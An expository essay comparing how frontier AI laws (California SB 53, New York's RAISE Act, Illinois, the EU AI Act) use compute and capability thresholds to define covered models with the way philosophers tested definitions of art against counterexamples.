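# Compute and capability thresholds as definitions of frontier AI models

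## What a definition of "frontier model" is for and which models it should pick out

A frontier model is one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models of its day. The term spread in 2023, when AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic adopted it and the British government used it for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. California, New York and Illinois now have statutes on frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act includes a closely related category called "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

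Each of these laws has to specify which models it covers. Most use a compute threshold, which covers a model if training it took more than a stated amount of computation. Some use a capability threshold, which covers a model if it can do certain things or do them at a stated level, and some combine the two. Critics object that such rules cover models that need no regulation, or miss models that do. Philosophers tested definitions of art in much the same way for decades, by looking for works that a definition wrongly included or left out. But nobody can show that a definition picks out the wrong models until someone has said which models it should pick out.

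### What hangs on the definition

People who follow the field can name the leading models without a definition. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, counted seven in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. A court could not use such a list, because it rests on one analyst's judgement and the next release may change it. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, says that if a statute leaves the term open, companies have to guess whether the law covers them. Some will carry out duties they don't have, while others will break a law they did not think applied to them, and the public will be harmed by weaker compliance and by lawsuits over the law's scope.

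California was the first American state to impose duties on developers of frontier models, with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, anyone who releases a frontier model must publish a transparency report on it. The developer must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over the model that kills or injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of the risk from using their own models in-house.

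New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has much the same structure. The governor signed its final form on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and it risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

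Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when it became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law's disclosure and whistleblower rules apply from 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo the audit apply a year later. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

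The three state laws require none of this for models outside the definition, though California encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their other models.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

The state laws define a frontier model, in almost identical words, as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. They define a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

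The number refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The total does not depend on how fast the hardware runs. A cluster of chips that performs 10^20 operations a second reaches 10^26 in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A cluster a hundred times slower reaches the same total in a little over three years, and the threshold applies equally to both models.

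Training compute serves as a proxy for capability. For a given type of model, more compute tends to go with more capability, and developers can estimate compute before training starts, whereas they can only test capability afterwards. The European Commission's edition of *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's preamble, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that capability is itself only a proxy for risk. The law therefore relies on two links, from compute to capability and from capability to risk. Either can fail, because a better training method can produce a more capable model from the same compute, and a capable model can turn out to be harmless.

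A necessary condition is one that everything in a class must meet, and a sufficient condition is enough by itself to place something in the class. Under the state laws, being a foundation model and exceeding 10^26 operations are each necessary, and together they are sufficient. Under the European rule, exceeding a lower compute threshold is sufficient for the law to presume that a general-purpose model belongs to the class. It is not necessary, because a model can also qualify through its capabilities or by a decision of the European Commission.

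The extension of a definition is the set of things it applies to. Definitions with different conditions can have the same extension, at least for a while. The final version of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At 2024 prices nobody could buy that much computation for less, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, so the definition had the same extension with or without the cost condition. If the bill had become law, the cost condition would have started to exclude some models as computing got cheaper.

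### Two ways to be wrong

The target class is the set of models that a rule is meant to cover, given its purpose. A model can be inside or outside this class, and the definition can cover the model or not, so there are four possibilities.

| | In the target class | Outside the target class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The definition covers the model** | Rightly covered | Wrongly covered: the definition is over-inclusive |
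| **The definition leaves the model out** | Wrongly left out: the definition is under-inclusive | Rightly left out |

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers models outside the target class, under-inclusive if it leaves out models in that class, and extensionally adequate if it covers exactly the models in the class. A single model wrongly covered or wrongly left out is a counterexample. If a model is wrongly covered, the definition's conditions are not sufficient for membership in the target class, and if one is wrongly left out, at least one of the conditions is not necessary.

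A definition can include models it should leave out and also miss models it should include, and a compute threshold easily does both. Raising the threshold removes models from the definition, and lowering it adds them back. A threshold can avoid both errors only if every foundation model in the target class took more compute to train than every foundation model outside it. If the rule is meant to cover dangerous models, and one harmless model took more compute to train than one dangerous model, no threshold will classify both correctly.

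What the number can never do is move a model from one column to the other. The purpose of the rule fixes the columns.

### Other things a legal definition must do

Lawyers want a definition to do more than cover the right models. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, lists six requirements, four from principles of European and American law and two from good legislative practice.

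| Requirement | What it demands | Where it comes from | Is it about extension? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No over-inclusiveness | Leave out cases that need no regulation, given the regulation's objective | Principle of proportionality | Yes |
| No under-inclusiveness | Include every case that the regulation should reach | Effectiveness | Yes |
| Precision | Make it possible to tell clearly whether a case falls under the definition | Legal certainty; the American vagueness doctrine | No |
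| Understandability | Keep to the natural use of language, so that people without expert knowledge can in principle apply it | Legal certainty; the vagueness doctrine | No |
| Practicability | Let people decide a case with little effort, from information they typically have | Good legislative practice | No |
| Flexibility | Accommodate technical progress without constant amendment | Good legislative practice | No |

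Schuett was writing about laws that regulate "artificial intelligence" as a whole, and found that existing definitions of the term failed the first three tests. They were over-inclusive because a program that plays board games also pursues goals but does not need regulating. Some were also under-inclusive. If AI means a system that achieves its goals, the law does not cover a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because of the same defect that makes it dangerous. The definitions clearly passed only the flexibility test. Schuett concedes that such yes-or-no verdicts are crude and that the list is probably incomplete.

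Only the first two requirements concern which models the definition covers. Flexibility is related, since a definition that fails to keep up with the technology usually becomes too wide or too narrow, but it concerns how well the definition will hold up rather than what it covers today. The remaining three concern whether people can use the definition at all. For example, "any model that will cause a catastrophe" would cover the right models, but no developer could apply it before the catastrophe.

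This largely explains the appeal of compute. The number of training operations is precise, and a developer knows it early. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of "frontier model" every year and to consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A definition that meets these criteria may be worth having even if it misclassifies some models. How many errors are too many is a separate question, and nobody can count them without knowing which models belong in the target class.

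### Two target classes under one name

Schuett defines over-inclusiveness relative to the regulation's objective. Regulation of frontier models could have at least two objectives, and people often confuse them.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Timothy Fist of the Center for a New American Security separate the two most clearly. In 2023 they held workshops with participants from universities, companies and civil society on how a regulation might define frontier AI. In their summary, they distinguish models at or beyond the current cutting edge of AI capabilities from any model above a certain level of risk.

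The moving edge can be defined narrowly or broadly. A narrow definition includes only models whose capabilities or scale are unprecedented. A broad one also includes models somewhat behind the leaders, and still advances as the leaders do. Sexton's list of seven models from seven companies fits the broad definition; the narrow one would exclude every model on the list that did nothing new. Under either definition, a model can leave the class without changing, because others have overtaken it.

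If a fixed level of risk defines frontier models, a model above that level still qualifies after better models appear, so over the years the class comes to include many systems far behind the state of the art. Toner and Fist note that "frontier" is an odd name for such a class. But the definition matches the reason most people give for regulating these models, which is that they might do serious harm.

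Research papers define frontier models both by how advanced they are and by how dangerous they could be. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, defines them as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Phuong and colleagues define them as the leading edge of general-purpose models. Anderljung and colleagues, whose 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation became a common reference point, define them as very capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to put public safety at grave risk. Schuett presents these definitions as similar, and they did pick out similar models in 2023, when people expected severe danger to appear first in the most advanced models, but they would pick out different models once the most advanced models and the dangerous ones were no longer the same.

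The best reason for a regulator worried about harm to focus on frontier models is that their abilities are hard to foresee. New models can have abilities that their developers neither planned nor predicted, and those that go beyond all earlier models are the most likely to surprise people. American law treats chemicals similarly. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to have a licence to manufacture a new chemical substance, meaning one that is not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. The licence requirement addresses what regulators do not yet know about new substances, while other rules can deal with familiar poisons, which are already on the list.

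Toner and Fist chose to target whichever models are the most advanced at a given time for a similar reason. They thought this target was more feasible, and paired it with duties meant to help the government anticipate AI developments, such as a register of large models listing their compute, performance and safety practices.

### Three models that divide the targets

Three cases show how far apart the two targets are.

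Suppose a model can give expert help to somebody making a biological weapon, and two years later a dozen better models are on the market. The old model is no longer at the moving edge, even if that edge is drawn broadly, but it is still above the level of risk because its help is as good as it ever was. The newer models would remove the added danger of the old one only if they were just as easy to get and just as likely to help a criminal. Even then, they would not excuse the old model under SB 53, because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that is publicly accessible in similar form only if the source is something other than a foundation model.

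The second case is a narrow biology model. Toner and Fist give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot hold a conversation or write software, as a kind of model that could pose serious risks in a more advanced form. They leave open how to treat it, but they recommend watching the frontier of general-purpose models, which excludes a specialised biology model however advanced it is in its own field. A definition that targets only risk would include it.

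Most actual proposals about risk don't define frontier models by risk alone. Anderljung and colleagues limit their definition to foundation models, which excludes narrow models however much harm they could do. The three state statutes also exclude them, by requiring a broad data set and general output. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, covered some narrow models by adding a second, much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That threshold only makes sense if the drafters were concerned with harm as well as with the most advanced general-purpose models.

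The third case is a hypothetical year in which no model is dangerous. The most capable model still belongs to the moving edge, which always has a member as long as somebody is building models, but no model is above the level of risk. A law aimed at risk should therefore cover no models and require no reports that year, while a law aimed at the edge should still cover the most capable model.

Developers and officials would have to examine the leading models to know that the year was harmless, and the duties to test and report exist for that purpose. The phrase "could possess" in the definition by Anderljung and colleagues partly addresses this problem, since it covers a model that there is reason to suspect, even if later tests clear it. This wording brings the second target closer to the first. The two targets still differ for a model that people have examined thoroughly and found safe, because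 it may still lead the field even though there is no longer any reason to suspect it.

| Model | Is it in the target class of models at the moving edge? | Is it in the target class of models above a level of risk? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A dangerous model that newer ones have overtaken | No | Yes |
| A dangerous but narrow biology model | No, if the edge is that of general-purpose models | Yes |
| The most capable model in a year when none is dangerous | Yes | No |

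The answers are opposite in every row, so the same result can be a success or a failure depending on the definition's target. A common complaint about fixed compute thresholds is that they will soon cover far too many models. Sexton cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that 239 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. Most of those models will be covered by mistake if the target is the moving edge, but if the target is a level of risk, all of them might belong, because that depends on what they can do and not on how many there are.

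### The purposes that the laws state

The European Union justifies its category by risk but defines that risk relative to the most advanced models. According to Recital 111 of the AI Act, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those high-impact capabilities. Read literally, this includes the most capable model even when no model is dangerous, and it lets a dangerous model drop out once others have overtaken it, though the Act allows the Commission to bring in models on other grounds, such as their market reach. The European Commission's edition of *Article 51* also requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect "the state of the art", which refers to progress in the field rather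 than an amount of harm.

California is more explicit. In the findings that open SB 53, the legislature wrote of a need to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" and to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems, without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also found that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". In a yearly review, the Department of Technology must advise on how to keep the term applied to foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and on its web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* it invited public comments until 1 June 2026.

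Catastrophic risk is also the reason for SB 53, and it appears in the law's findings and most of its duties. The legislature chose to look for that risk at the frontier as it moves, which fits a statute that mostly requires disclosure. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency and building evidence for later regulation, which is close to what Toner and Fist had recommended two years earlier.

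New York copied California's definition and many of its findings. The 2026 bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), keeps the concern that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks" and the call for care in proportion to foreseeable risk. It drops the findings about tracking the frontier, sparing companies behind it, and leaving models that the frontier has overtaken to a future law. These omissions may owe more to negotiation than to theory, so they support only tentative conclusions. But New York's stated purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk, which is much closer to Toner and Fist's second target. The Senate's version of the Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, goes straight from its title to its definitions, so readers have to infer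 its purpose from its duties, which are nearly all about catastrophic risk.

The same definition, covering the same models, therefore serves statutes with different stated aims. A dangerous foundation model that was trained on less than 10^26 operations and is no longer near the front of the field falls outside all three statutes. Such a model is a counterexample to the definition when judged by New York's stated purpose. California's legislature foresaw such a model and decided to leave it for later.

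## How philosophers tested definitions of art with counterexamples

Since the middle of the twentieth century, much of the philosophical debate over the definition of art has relied on counterexamples. A classical definition gives one or more conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for something to be art. A critic can refute it with something that meets all the conditions but is not art, or with a work of art that does not meet all of them.

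A counterexample works only if both sides agree about the case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* lists kinds of case on which philosophers mostly agree. A definition should include mediocre art, because a bad play is still a play ("your cake is a work of art" is praise, not classification). It should also include work by people who have no concept of art, and forms that nobody has invented yet. It should exclude trees and peacock feathers, ordinary artifacts such as shoelaces, even handsome ones, and attempts at music or painting that fail so badly that the result is not recognisable as such. Christmas trees and children's drawings are unclear cases, and a good definition should either classify them or explain why they are hard to classify.

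Philosophers expect a definition of art to cover all artworks and nothing else. A complete list of the world's artworks would do this today, but hardly any philosopher would accept it as a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* (2007) gives the objection that a list does not explain why its items are on it or help classify new cases.

### Imitation, expression and form

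For about two thousand years, philosophers usually defined art as imitation. Plato and Aristotle grouped poetry, sculpture, painting and music under mimesis, the imitation or representation of things. As late as 1746, Charles Batteux held that representation was the essence of the fine arts, and he criticized music that imitated nothing. Counterexamples to this definition include abstract paintings, which are art but represent nothing, and passports, which represent their holders but are not art.

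Defenders of the theory stretched the notion of imitation. Roger Scruton and Philippe Schlenker argue that even purely instrumental music represents movements or changes of feeling, or is a metaphor for them. Hepburn (1999), in *Theories of Art*, describes the representational theory broadly enough to include any setting forth of aspects of reality. That may well bring in the abstract painting, but the definition still wrongly covers the passport, and now covers more things like it, because loosening a condition can add works that were left out but can't exclude anything.

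Philosophers next tried defining art as the expression of feeling. In *What Is Art?* (1898) Leo Tolstoy held that artists call up a feeling they have had and pass it on through lines, colours, sounds or words, so that others feel it too. Albrecht Dürer's *Hare*, a meticulous study from nature, does not obviously pass on any feeling, and neither does Andy Warhol's *Empire*, an eight-hour static shot of the Empire State Building. Robin Collingwood dropped the requirement that the audience feel anything. Susanne Langer also dropped the requirement that artists feel what they express, as long as they can imagine it, and she counted being struck by a contrast of colours as a feeling. Dürer's *Hare* probably counts as art under her version. Edgar Allan Poe, who described composing "The Raven" as if it were a mathematical problem, is a harder case for Collingwood than for Langer. But love letters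 and insults also express feelings, sometimes brilliantly, and no version of the theory gives a reason to exclude them.

In 1914, Clive Bell defined art by its "significant form", a combination of lines and colours that moves the viewer aesthetically. He thought the windows at Chartres, Persian bowls, Chinese carpets and Cézanne's paintings all had it. The definition covers both abstract and unemotional art. The famous counterexample is *Fountain*, the urinal that Marcel Duchamp presented as a work of art in 1917. Duchamp chose it for its lack of aesthetic qualities, so a viewer who admires its curves and whiteness has missed the point of the work. Bell's definition also includes things that are not art, such as the many well-designed cars whose form moves people. Weitz (1956), in *The Role of Theory in Aesthetics*, added that the definition is circular, because it explains significant form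 partly by our response to significant form.

Monroe Beardsley and Nick Zangwill later based the theory on an object's purpose instead of its appearance. In Zangwill's version, the maker must have had the insight that certain colours, shapes or sounds would produce certain aesthetic properties, and must have used them to give the object those properties, with at least minimal success. This definition excludes peacock feathers but includes some cake decorations. It also excludes novels, because readers do not perceive the elegance of a plot with their eyes or ears. Zangwill accepts the exclusion of novels and says we call literature art only by a kind of metaphor.

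Beardsley flatly denied that Duchamp's "ready-mades", including *Fountain*, were art. Zangwill calls such works parasitic on ordinary art and treats them as borderline cases that should not decide between theories. Neither position is absurd, and both show a limit of the method, because a counterexample does not refute a philosopher who rejects the verdict it depends on.

### Two boxes that look the same

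In 1964 Warhol exhibited *Brillo Boxes*, which look just like the boxes of Brillo soap pads in a supermarket. Arthur Danto argued that same year that nothing visible in Warhol's boxes makes them art, since the supermarket's boxes look the same and are not art.

This argument is stronger than the one from *Fountain* because the pair of boxes counts against any definition that defines art by how a thing looks, including definitions nobody has proposed yet, while the urinal is a counterexample to one proposed condition. It has less force against Tolstoy, whose condition concerns what passes between artist and audience, and no force against someone who denies that Warhol's boxes are art.

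Danto said the difference came from the "artworld", an atmosphere of art theory. If Picasso dips a tie in blue paint, knowing the history of art and meaning to comment on it, the tie can be a work of art, but not if a child does the same to make the tie prettier. Danto was willing to accept that, by this reasoning, the cave painters of Lascaux made no art because they had no art theory.

George Dickie wanted a definition along these lines without that result. In his early version, from 1969 and 1974, a work of art is an artifact on which somebody acting for the artworld has conferred the status of candidate for appreciation. Dickie compared this to making somebody a candidate for alderman. Nobody has to appreciate the object. The child's tie becomes art if the father is a museum curator and exhibits it, and *Fountain* and the Brillo boxes qualify easily.

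The counterexamples come from people who worked outside any artworld. Aloïse Corbaz and Judith Scott made what critics call art brut, or outsider art. Most people would say that the curators who first exhibited such work discovered art that already existed. The Pirahã, a small group of hunter-gatherers in the Amazon, sing complex, expressive songs but have no galleries, critics or art schools.

Dickie's 1984 version no longer requires anyone to confer status on an artifact, and consists of five definitions that refer to one another. An artist is someone who takes part with understanding in making a work of art. A work of art is an artifact of a kind that people create to present to an artworld public. A public is a set of people who are prepared, to some degree, to understand what they are shown. The artworld is the totality of artworld systems, and an artworld system is a framework in which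 artists present works to an artworld public. An unexhibited painting now counts as art without further argument, because paintings are the kind of thing that artists present. The definitions are circular. Dickie had admitted this of the early version too, but replied that one can describe the artworld informatively through its history and organisation. David Davies pointed out that commerce also has makers who understand what they are doing, products of a kind intended for a public, and a framework for presenting them, so the five definitions seem to fit the "commerceworld" as well.

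Richard Wollheim put the most serious objection as a dilemma. If the people who act for the artworld have reasons for conferring the status of art on an object, such as its beauty or originality, those reasons are enough to settle whether it is art, and the institution is redundant. If they have no reasons, the status is arbitrary, and it is hard to see why anyone should take it seriously.

The first half of the dilemma needs more argument. Voters have reasons for choosing an alderman, but the vote, not those reasons, makes the winner an alderman. Dickie's comparison suggests that art could work the same way. Corbaz's drawings undermine the comparison. Nobody was an alderman before the vote, but the drawings do seem to have been art before the exhibition, and this seems to have given the curators good reason to exhibit them.

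An institutionalist can also say that the artworld always has some reason for calling something art, but not always the same one. Derek Matravers calls this weak institutionalism. It avoids the charge of arbitrariness because every decision has a reason, and it partly avoids redundancy because no single reason could replace the institution in the definition. However, it leaves artworks with very little in common beyond the fact that somebody had some reason to call them art.

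### Descent from earlier art

Jerrold Levinson kept the idea that a work is art because of its relation to something else, but he chose its relation to earlier art. Under his definition, first published in 1979, an artwork is a thing that somebody has seriously intended to be regarded in any of the ways in which people correctly regarded earlier artworks. The maker need not know any art history. Levinson considers an entirely isolated individual, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with Mowgli from *The Jungle Book*. If Mowgli builds a sculpture of coloured stones for the panther Bagheera to look at closely and admire, it is art, because people look at earlier sculptures in the same way. The definition also allows the artworld to be wrong, so a historian who catalogues an Inuit toy as an artwork is mistaken if its maker had no intention of the right kind.

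The definition traces each work back to earlier ones, but the first artworks had no predecessors. They must be art for some other reason, and that reason might also explain why all the later ones are art. Levinson at first simply stipulated that the first arts are art. Gregory Currie sharpened the problem by imagining that explorers find objects made by Martians long before there was any art on Earth. We would call these objects art without hesitation, and human art history could not be our reason.

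Levinson answered that we would recognise an alien tradition as art by its aesthetic concerns, but only because aesthetic concerns happen to have dominated our own tradition from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with a parallel from science. If we discovered a civilisation that could predict the physical world with great precision, we might say it had science because our own science has always aimed at explanation, but it would not follow that science has no essential connection with explanation. The parallel is persuasive, and the historical definition still needs an account of what made the first art art.

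On the other side, a five-year-old who draws a picture for the fridge wants it to look beautiful and wants people to admire it, much as painters do, but few people would call every such drawing an artwork.

### Weitz's open concept

Morris Weitz argued in 1956, before Danto, Dickie or Levinson had published any of this, that nobody would ever find a correct definition of art. He had once proposed one himself, defining art as an organic whole of interrelated parts. His 1956 argument goes roughly as follows.

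1. A concept is open if a case can arise that calls for a decision, either to extend the concept to the new case or to close it and invent another concept.
2. If a concept has necessary and sufficient conditions, it is closed, because the conditions settle every case and leave nothing to decide.
3. Artists keep producing cases that call for such decisions, and there is no end to them in sight.
4. So art is an open concept.
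5. So art has no necessary and sufficient conditions.

Most of the support for the third premise comes from particular kinds of art. Weitz says that when critics asked whether *Finnegans Wake* was a novel, they were deciding whether it was similar enough to books they already called novels, not checking it against a set of defining properties. Those earlier books had also differed from one another. Sometimes the answer is no and people introduce a new concept, as when somebody calls a thing a mobile rather than a sculpture.

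Dickie objected that "art" could be a closed concept even if the concepts for kinds of art, such as "novel" and "sculpture", were open. Similarly, entomologists may keep discovering new species of dragonfly, but that does not make "insect" an open concept. Weitz also said that his argument applies to "art" directly, so Dickie's objection weakens the evidence more than it refutes the conclusion.

The second premise looks weaker. People may have to decide about a new case because they do not yet know what the conditions are, or because applying them takes judgement. A definition can also allow for novelty. Levinson's refers to whatever art existed before, so it can cover a form that nobody has thought of without being reworded. Weitz also thought it ludicrous to close the concept of art because doing so would rule out creativity. That is a reason not to impose a definition on artists, but a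 true definition might still exist.

Weitz allowed that a concept can be closed if somebody has drawn its boundary "for a special purpose". "Extant Greek tragedy" is closed because it covers a fixed set of plays, so a critic's list of what they have in common can be right or wrong. "Tragedy" is open, since a playwright could still write one without a hero. According to Weitz, the mistake is to define the closed class and then present the result as a definition of tragedy.

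Instead of a definition, Weitz offered resemblance, an idea he borrowed from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on games. Wittgenstein observed that board games, card games and ball games share no one feature, only overlapping similarities like those among members of a family. *Family Resemblances and Generalization concerning the Arts* (Mandelbaum, 1965) tested this idea with counterexamples. Someone who shuffles cards, lays them out in piles and turns them over one by one may be telling fortunes, which looks very much like solitaire but is not a game. Two boys in an angry fight look like wrestlers, but they are not playing a game either.

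Mandelbaum argued that members of a family are related by common ancestry, which cannot be seen in their faces. Resemblance is not enough, since strangers can look alike. Games might likewise share a purpose that no rule book mentions, and artworks might share a relation, such as having a maker who created them for some actual or possible audience. Mandelbaum did not claim that there must be such a common feature, only that Wittgenstein's followers had looked for it among visible features. Danto had made a similar point with his boxes a year earlier, and Dickie and Levinson later proposed relations of this kind. Duchamp's snow shovel supports Mandelbaum's argument, since it resembles other snow shovels far more than it resembles any earlier work of art.

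### Clusters and disjunctions

Berys Gaut revived Weitz's position in 2000 with a list of ten properties that count towards being art:

- positive aesthetic qualities, such as beauty
- expression of emotion
- intellectual challenge
- formal complexity and coherence
- a capacity to convey complex meanings
- an individual point of view
- creative imagination
- a high degree of skill
- membership of an established artistic form
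- an intention to make a work of art

This is a cluster account. Something with all ten properties is art, and some smaller combinations are also enough. Every artwork must have some of the properties, but no single one is necessary, so two artworks can have nothing on the list in common. The only thing Gaut requires of every artwork is that it be an artifact, or at least the product of action. *Fountain* can lack beauty and skill and still qualify because it is intellectually challenging and original, and because Duchamp intended it to be art. Some combinations are not enough, since a philosophy paper can be challenging, complex, rich in meaning and individual in outlook without being art.

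Several critics replied that the cluster account is a definition after all. Ten properties give 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, counting the empty one. Suppose that combinations A, B and C are sufficient, and that the only other sufficient combinations are those that contain one of them. Then a thing is art if and only if it is an artifact and has A or B or C. A real version would be much longer but still finite, and it would have the classical form with a disjunction (alternatives joined by "or") in place of F. Fokt (2014), in *The Cluster Account of Art*, considers the dispute largely terminological. That seems right about whether to call the account a definition, but if the critics are right, Gaut has shown only that art has no short definition, while Weitz had argued that it has no definition at all.

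Aaron Meskin raised a related objection, that cluster theorists need to explain why some properties are on their list and others are not. Many artworks are expensive, for example, but being expensive is not on the list. Beardsley had already mocked arbitrary groupings with the word "flamp", meaning anything that is either a flower or a lamp. Murphy (2012), in *The Expanded Cluster Account of Art*, answers that the practices of the artworld determine which properties are relevant. This answer works, but it brings back the institution that cluster theorists had hoped to do without.

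Fokt draws the same conclusion from historical examples. Art historians consider Duccio's *Maestà*, an altarpiece finished in 1311, highly original because it made the Virgin Mary look more human and approachable. A modern painter who changed an established image that little would get no credit for originality. Kazimir Malevich's *Black Square* of 1915 is art partly because it was so original, but if somebody had painted the same square in the seventeenth century, people would probably not call it art even now. So either the properties on the list or the combinations of them that are sufficient for art differ from period to period.

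Fokt turns this into a dilemma. The cluster account could keep a single list and add a separate version of each property for each period. Ten periods would then give 100 properties and about 1.27 × 10^30 combinations to inspect, though that figure exaggerates the difficulty, since judging an altarpiece doesn't require knowing what counted as skill in 1915. Alternatively, the account could use a separate list for each period, which is manageable. But it would then have to explain why the lists differ, and the obvious explanation is what the societies of each period expected of art, which would make the account depend on an institution again.

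Other philosophers accept the disjunction and try to give it some order. Robert Stecker argues that something can be art at a given time in two ways. It can belong to one of the central art forms of that time, if its maker intended it to fulfil a function that art then has. Or it can be any artifact that fulfils such a function with excellence. A superb quilt could qualify in the second way even when nobody regarded quilting as an art form. Stecker says that one can only list the central art forms, so his definition still relies on the kind of list that philosophers wanted to avoid.

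Stephen Davies's definition counts something as art if it excels in pursuing aesthetic goals, belongs to an established art form, or results from a suitably executed intention to make art. Davies explains that the first condition accounts for the earliest art, and that the other two became possible once traditions had grown out of it. This explanation answers the "flamp" objection better than Gaut does, and it supplies the beginning that Levinson's historical account lacked. Because it makes every work of art descend from prehistoric human art, it excludes works by Currie's Martians.

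### Asking people who are not philosophers

In these arguments, philosophers mostly relied on their own sense of what counts as art. In *What Is Art?*, Mikalonytė and Kneer used two online experiments to ask the public instead. They recruited 1,511 people in the United States and kept 888 after excluding those who were not native English speakers, failed an attention check or answered too fast.

Each participant read one short story. In the painting version, a person either decides to paint a picture or accidentally knocks jars of paint onto an empty canvas. The result is either beautiful and awe-inspiring or ordinary and dull. It then either ends up in a museum and in art history books or never gets any attention from critics. Combining these three features gave eight stories about a painting, and there were eight similar ones about a piece of music. Participants rated their agreement with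 the statement "The object is art" from 1 to 7.

All three features raised the ratings, but by different amounts. Mikalonyte and Kneer's *The Folk Concept of Art* (2023), a longer draft of the study, reports the two experiments separately. The percentages below are effect sizes (partial eta squared). Each is the share of the variation in ratings that a feature explains once the effects of the other features are set aside.

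| | Painting (461 participants) | Music (427 participants) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intentional creation | 12% | 3% |
| Beauty | 9% | 12% |
| Institutional recognition | 2% | 3% |

No feature was necessary. Across the two experiments combined, the average rating was above the midpoint of the scale for every combination of features except the two that lacked both beauty and intention. Participants therefore tended to count a beautiful spill as art even when critics ignored it, though they did not regard the person who spilled the paint as an artist. Accepting art without an artist contradicts almost every definition in the debate, including Gaut's cluster account, which has one fixed requirement.

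The evidence that any one feature is sufficient is weaker. Musical pieces with only one of the three features got average ratings of about 4.5, and none of those ratings was clearly above the midpoint after correction for the number of comparisons. The rating for a painting whose only feature was beauty wasn't clearly above the midpoint either. Recognition by critics and museums was not enough for paintings that were neither beautiful nor intentional, which is a problem for Dickie's definition if a definition of art should capture the ordinary concept.

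Mikalonytė and Kneer conclude that the ordinary concept of art is probably a cluster concept. They concede that more research is needed to tell a cluster concept from a disjunctive definition, and that some property they did not test could still be necessary. Their results also call for caution because an average above the midpoint can occur even if some people insist on intention and others do not care about it. In addition, the "accidental" music story describes a person trying out new software who deliberately enters random notes, which is less clearly an accident than knocking over a jar. This may be one reason why intention mattered so much less for music.

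### Whose judgements count

How much such results matter depends on the purpose of the definition. Many philosophers, including Stecker and Davies, say that a definition should fit the way people commonly think about art, which makes a survey relevant evidence. Others want to describe how people should think about art. They can set the survey aside, but they still need to explain why so many people are mistaken.

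Richard Kamber asked experts about a series of hard cases instead, and their verdicts did not match any theory either. Almost half of the art professionals in his study classified a Bugatti car as art. Peg Brand Weiser argues that the people with the power to declare things art have mostly been white men, and that definitions that rely on their verdicts inherit their biases. Galleries and museums began to honour quilts only in the later twentieth century, so a definition that included quilts would have looked too broad if the experts of 1950 had supplied the test cases.

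Dominic Lopes thinks disputes over the hardest cases will always end in stalemate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument, philosophers who disagree about whether Duchamp's bottle rack is art also disagree about what makes a theory of art good, so neither side can appeal to a standard the other accepts. Lopes proposes to define music, painting and the other arts one by one, and to count a thing as art if it belongs to any of them.

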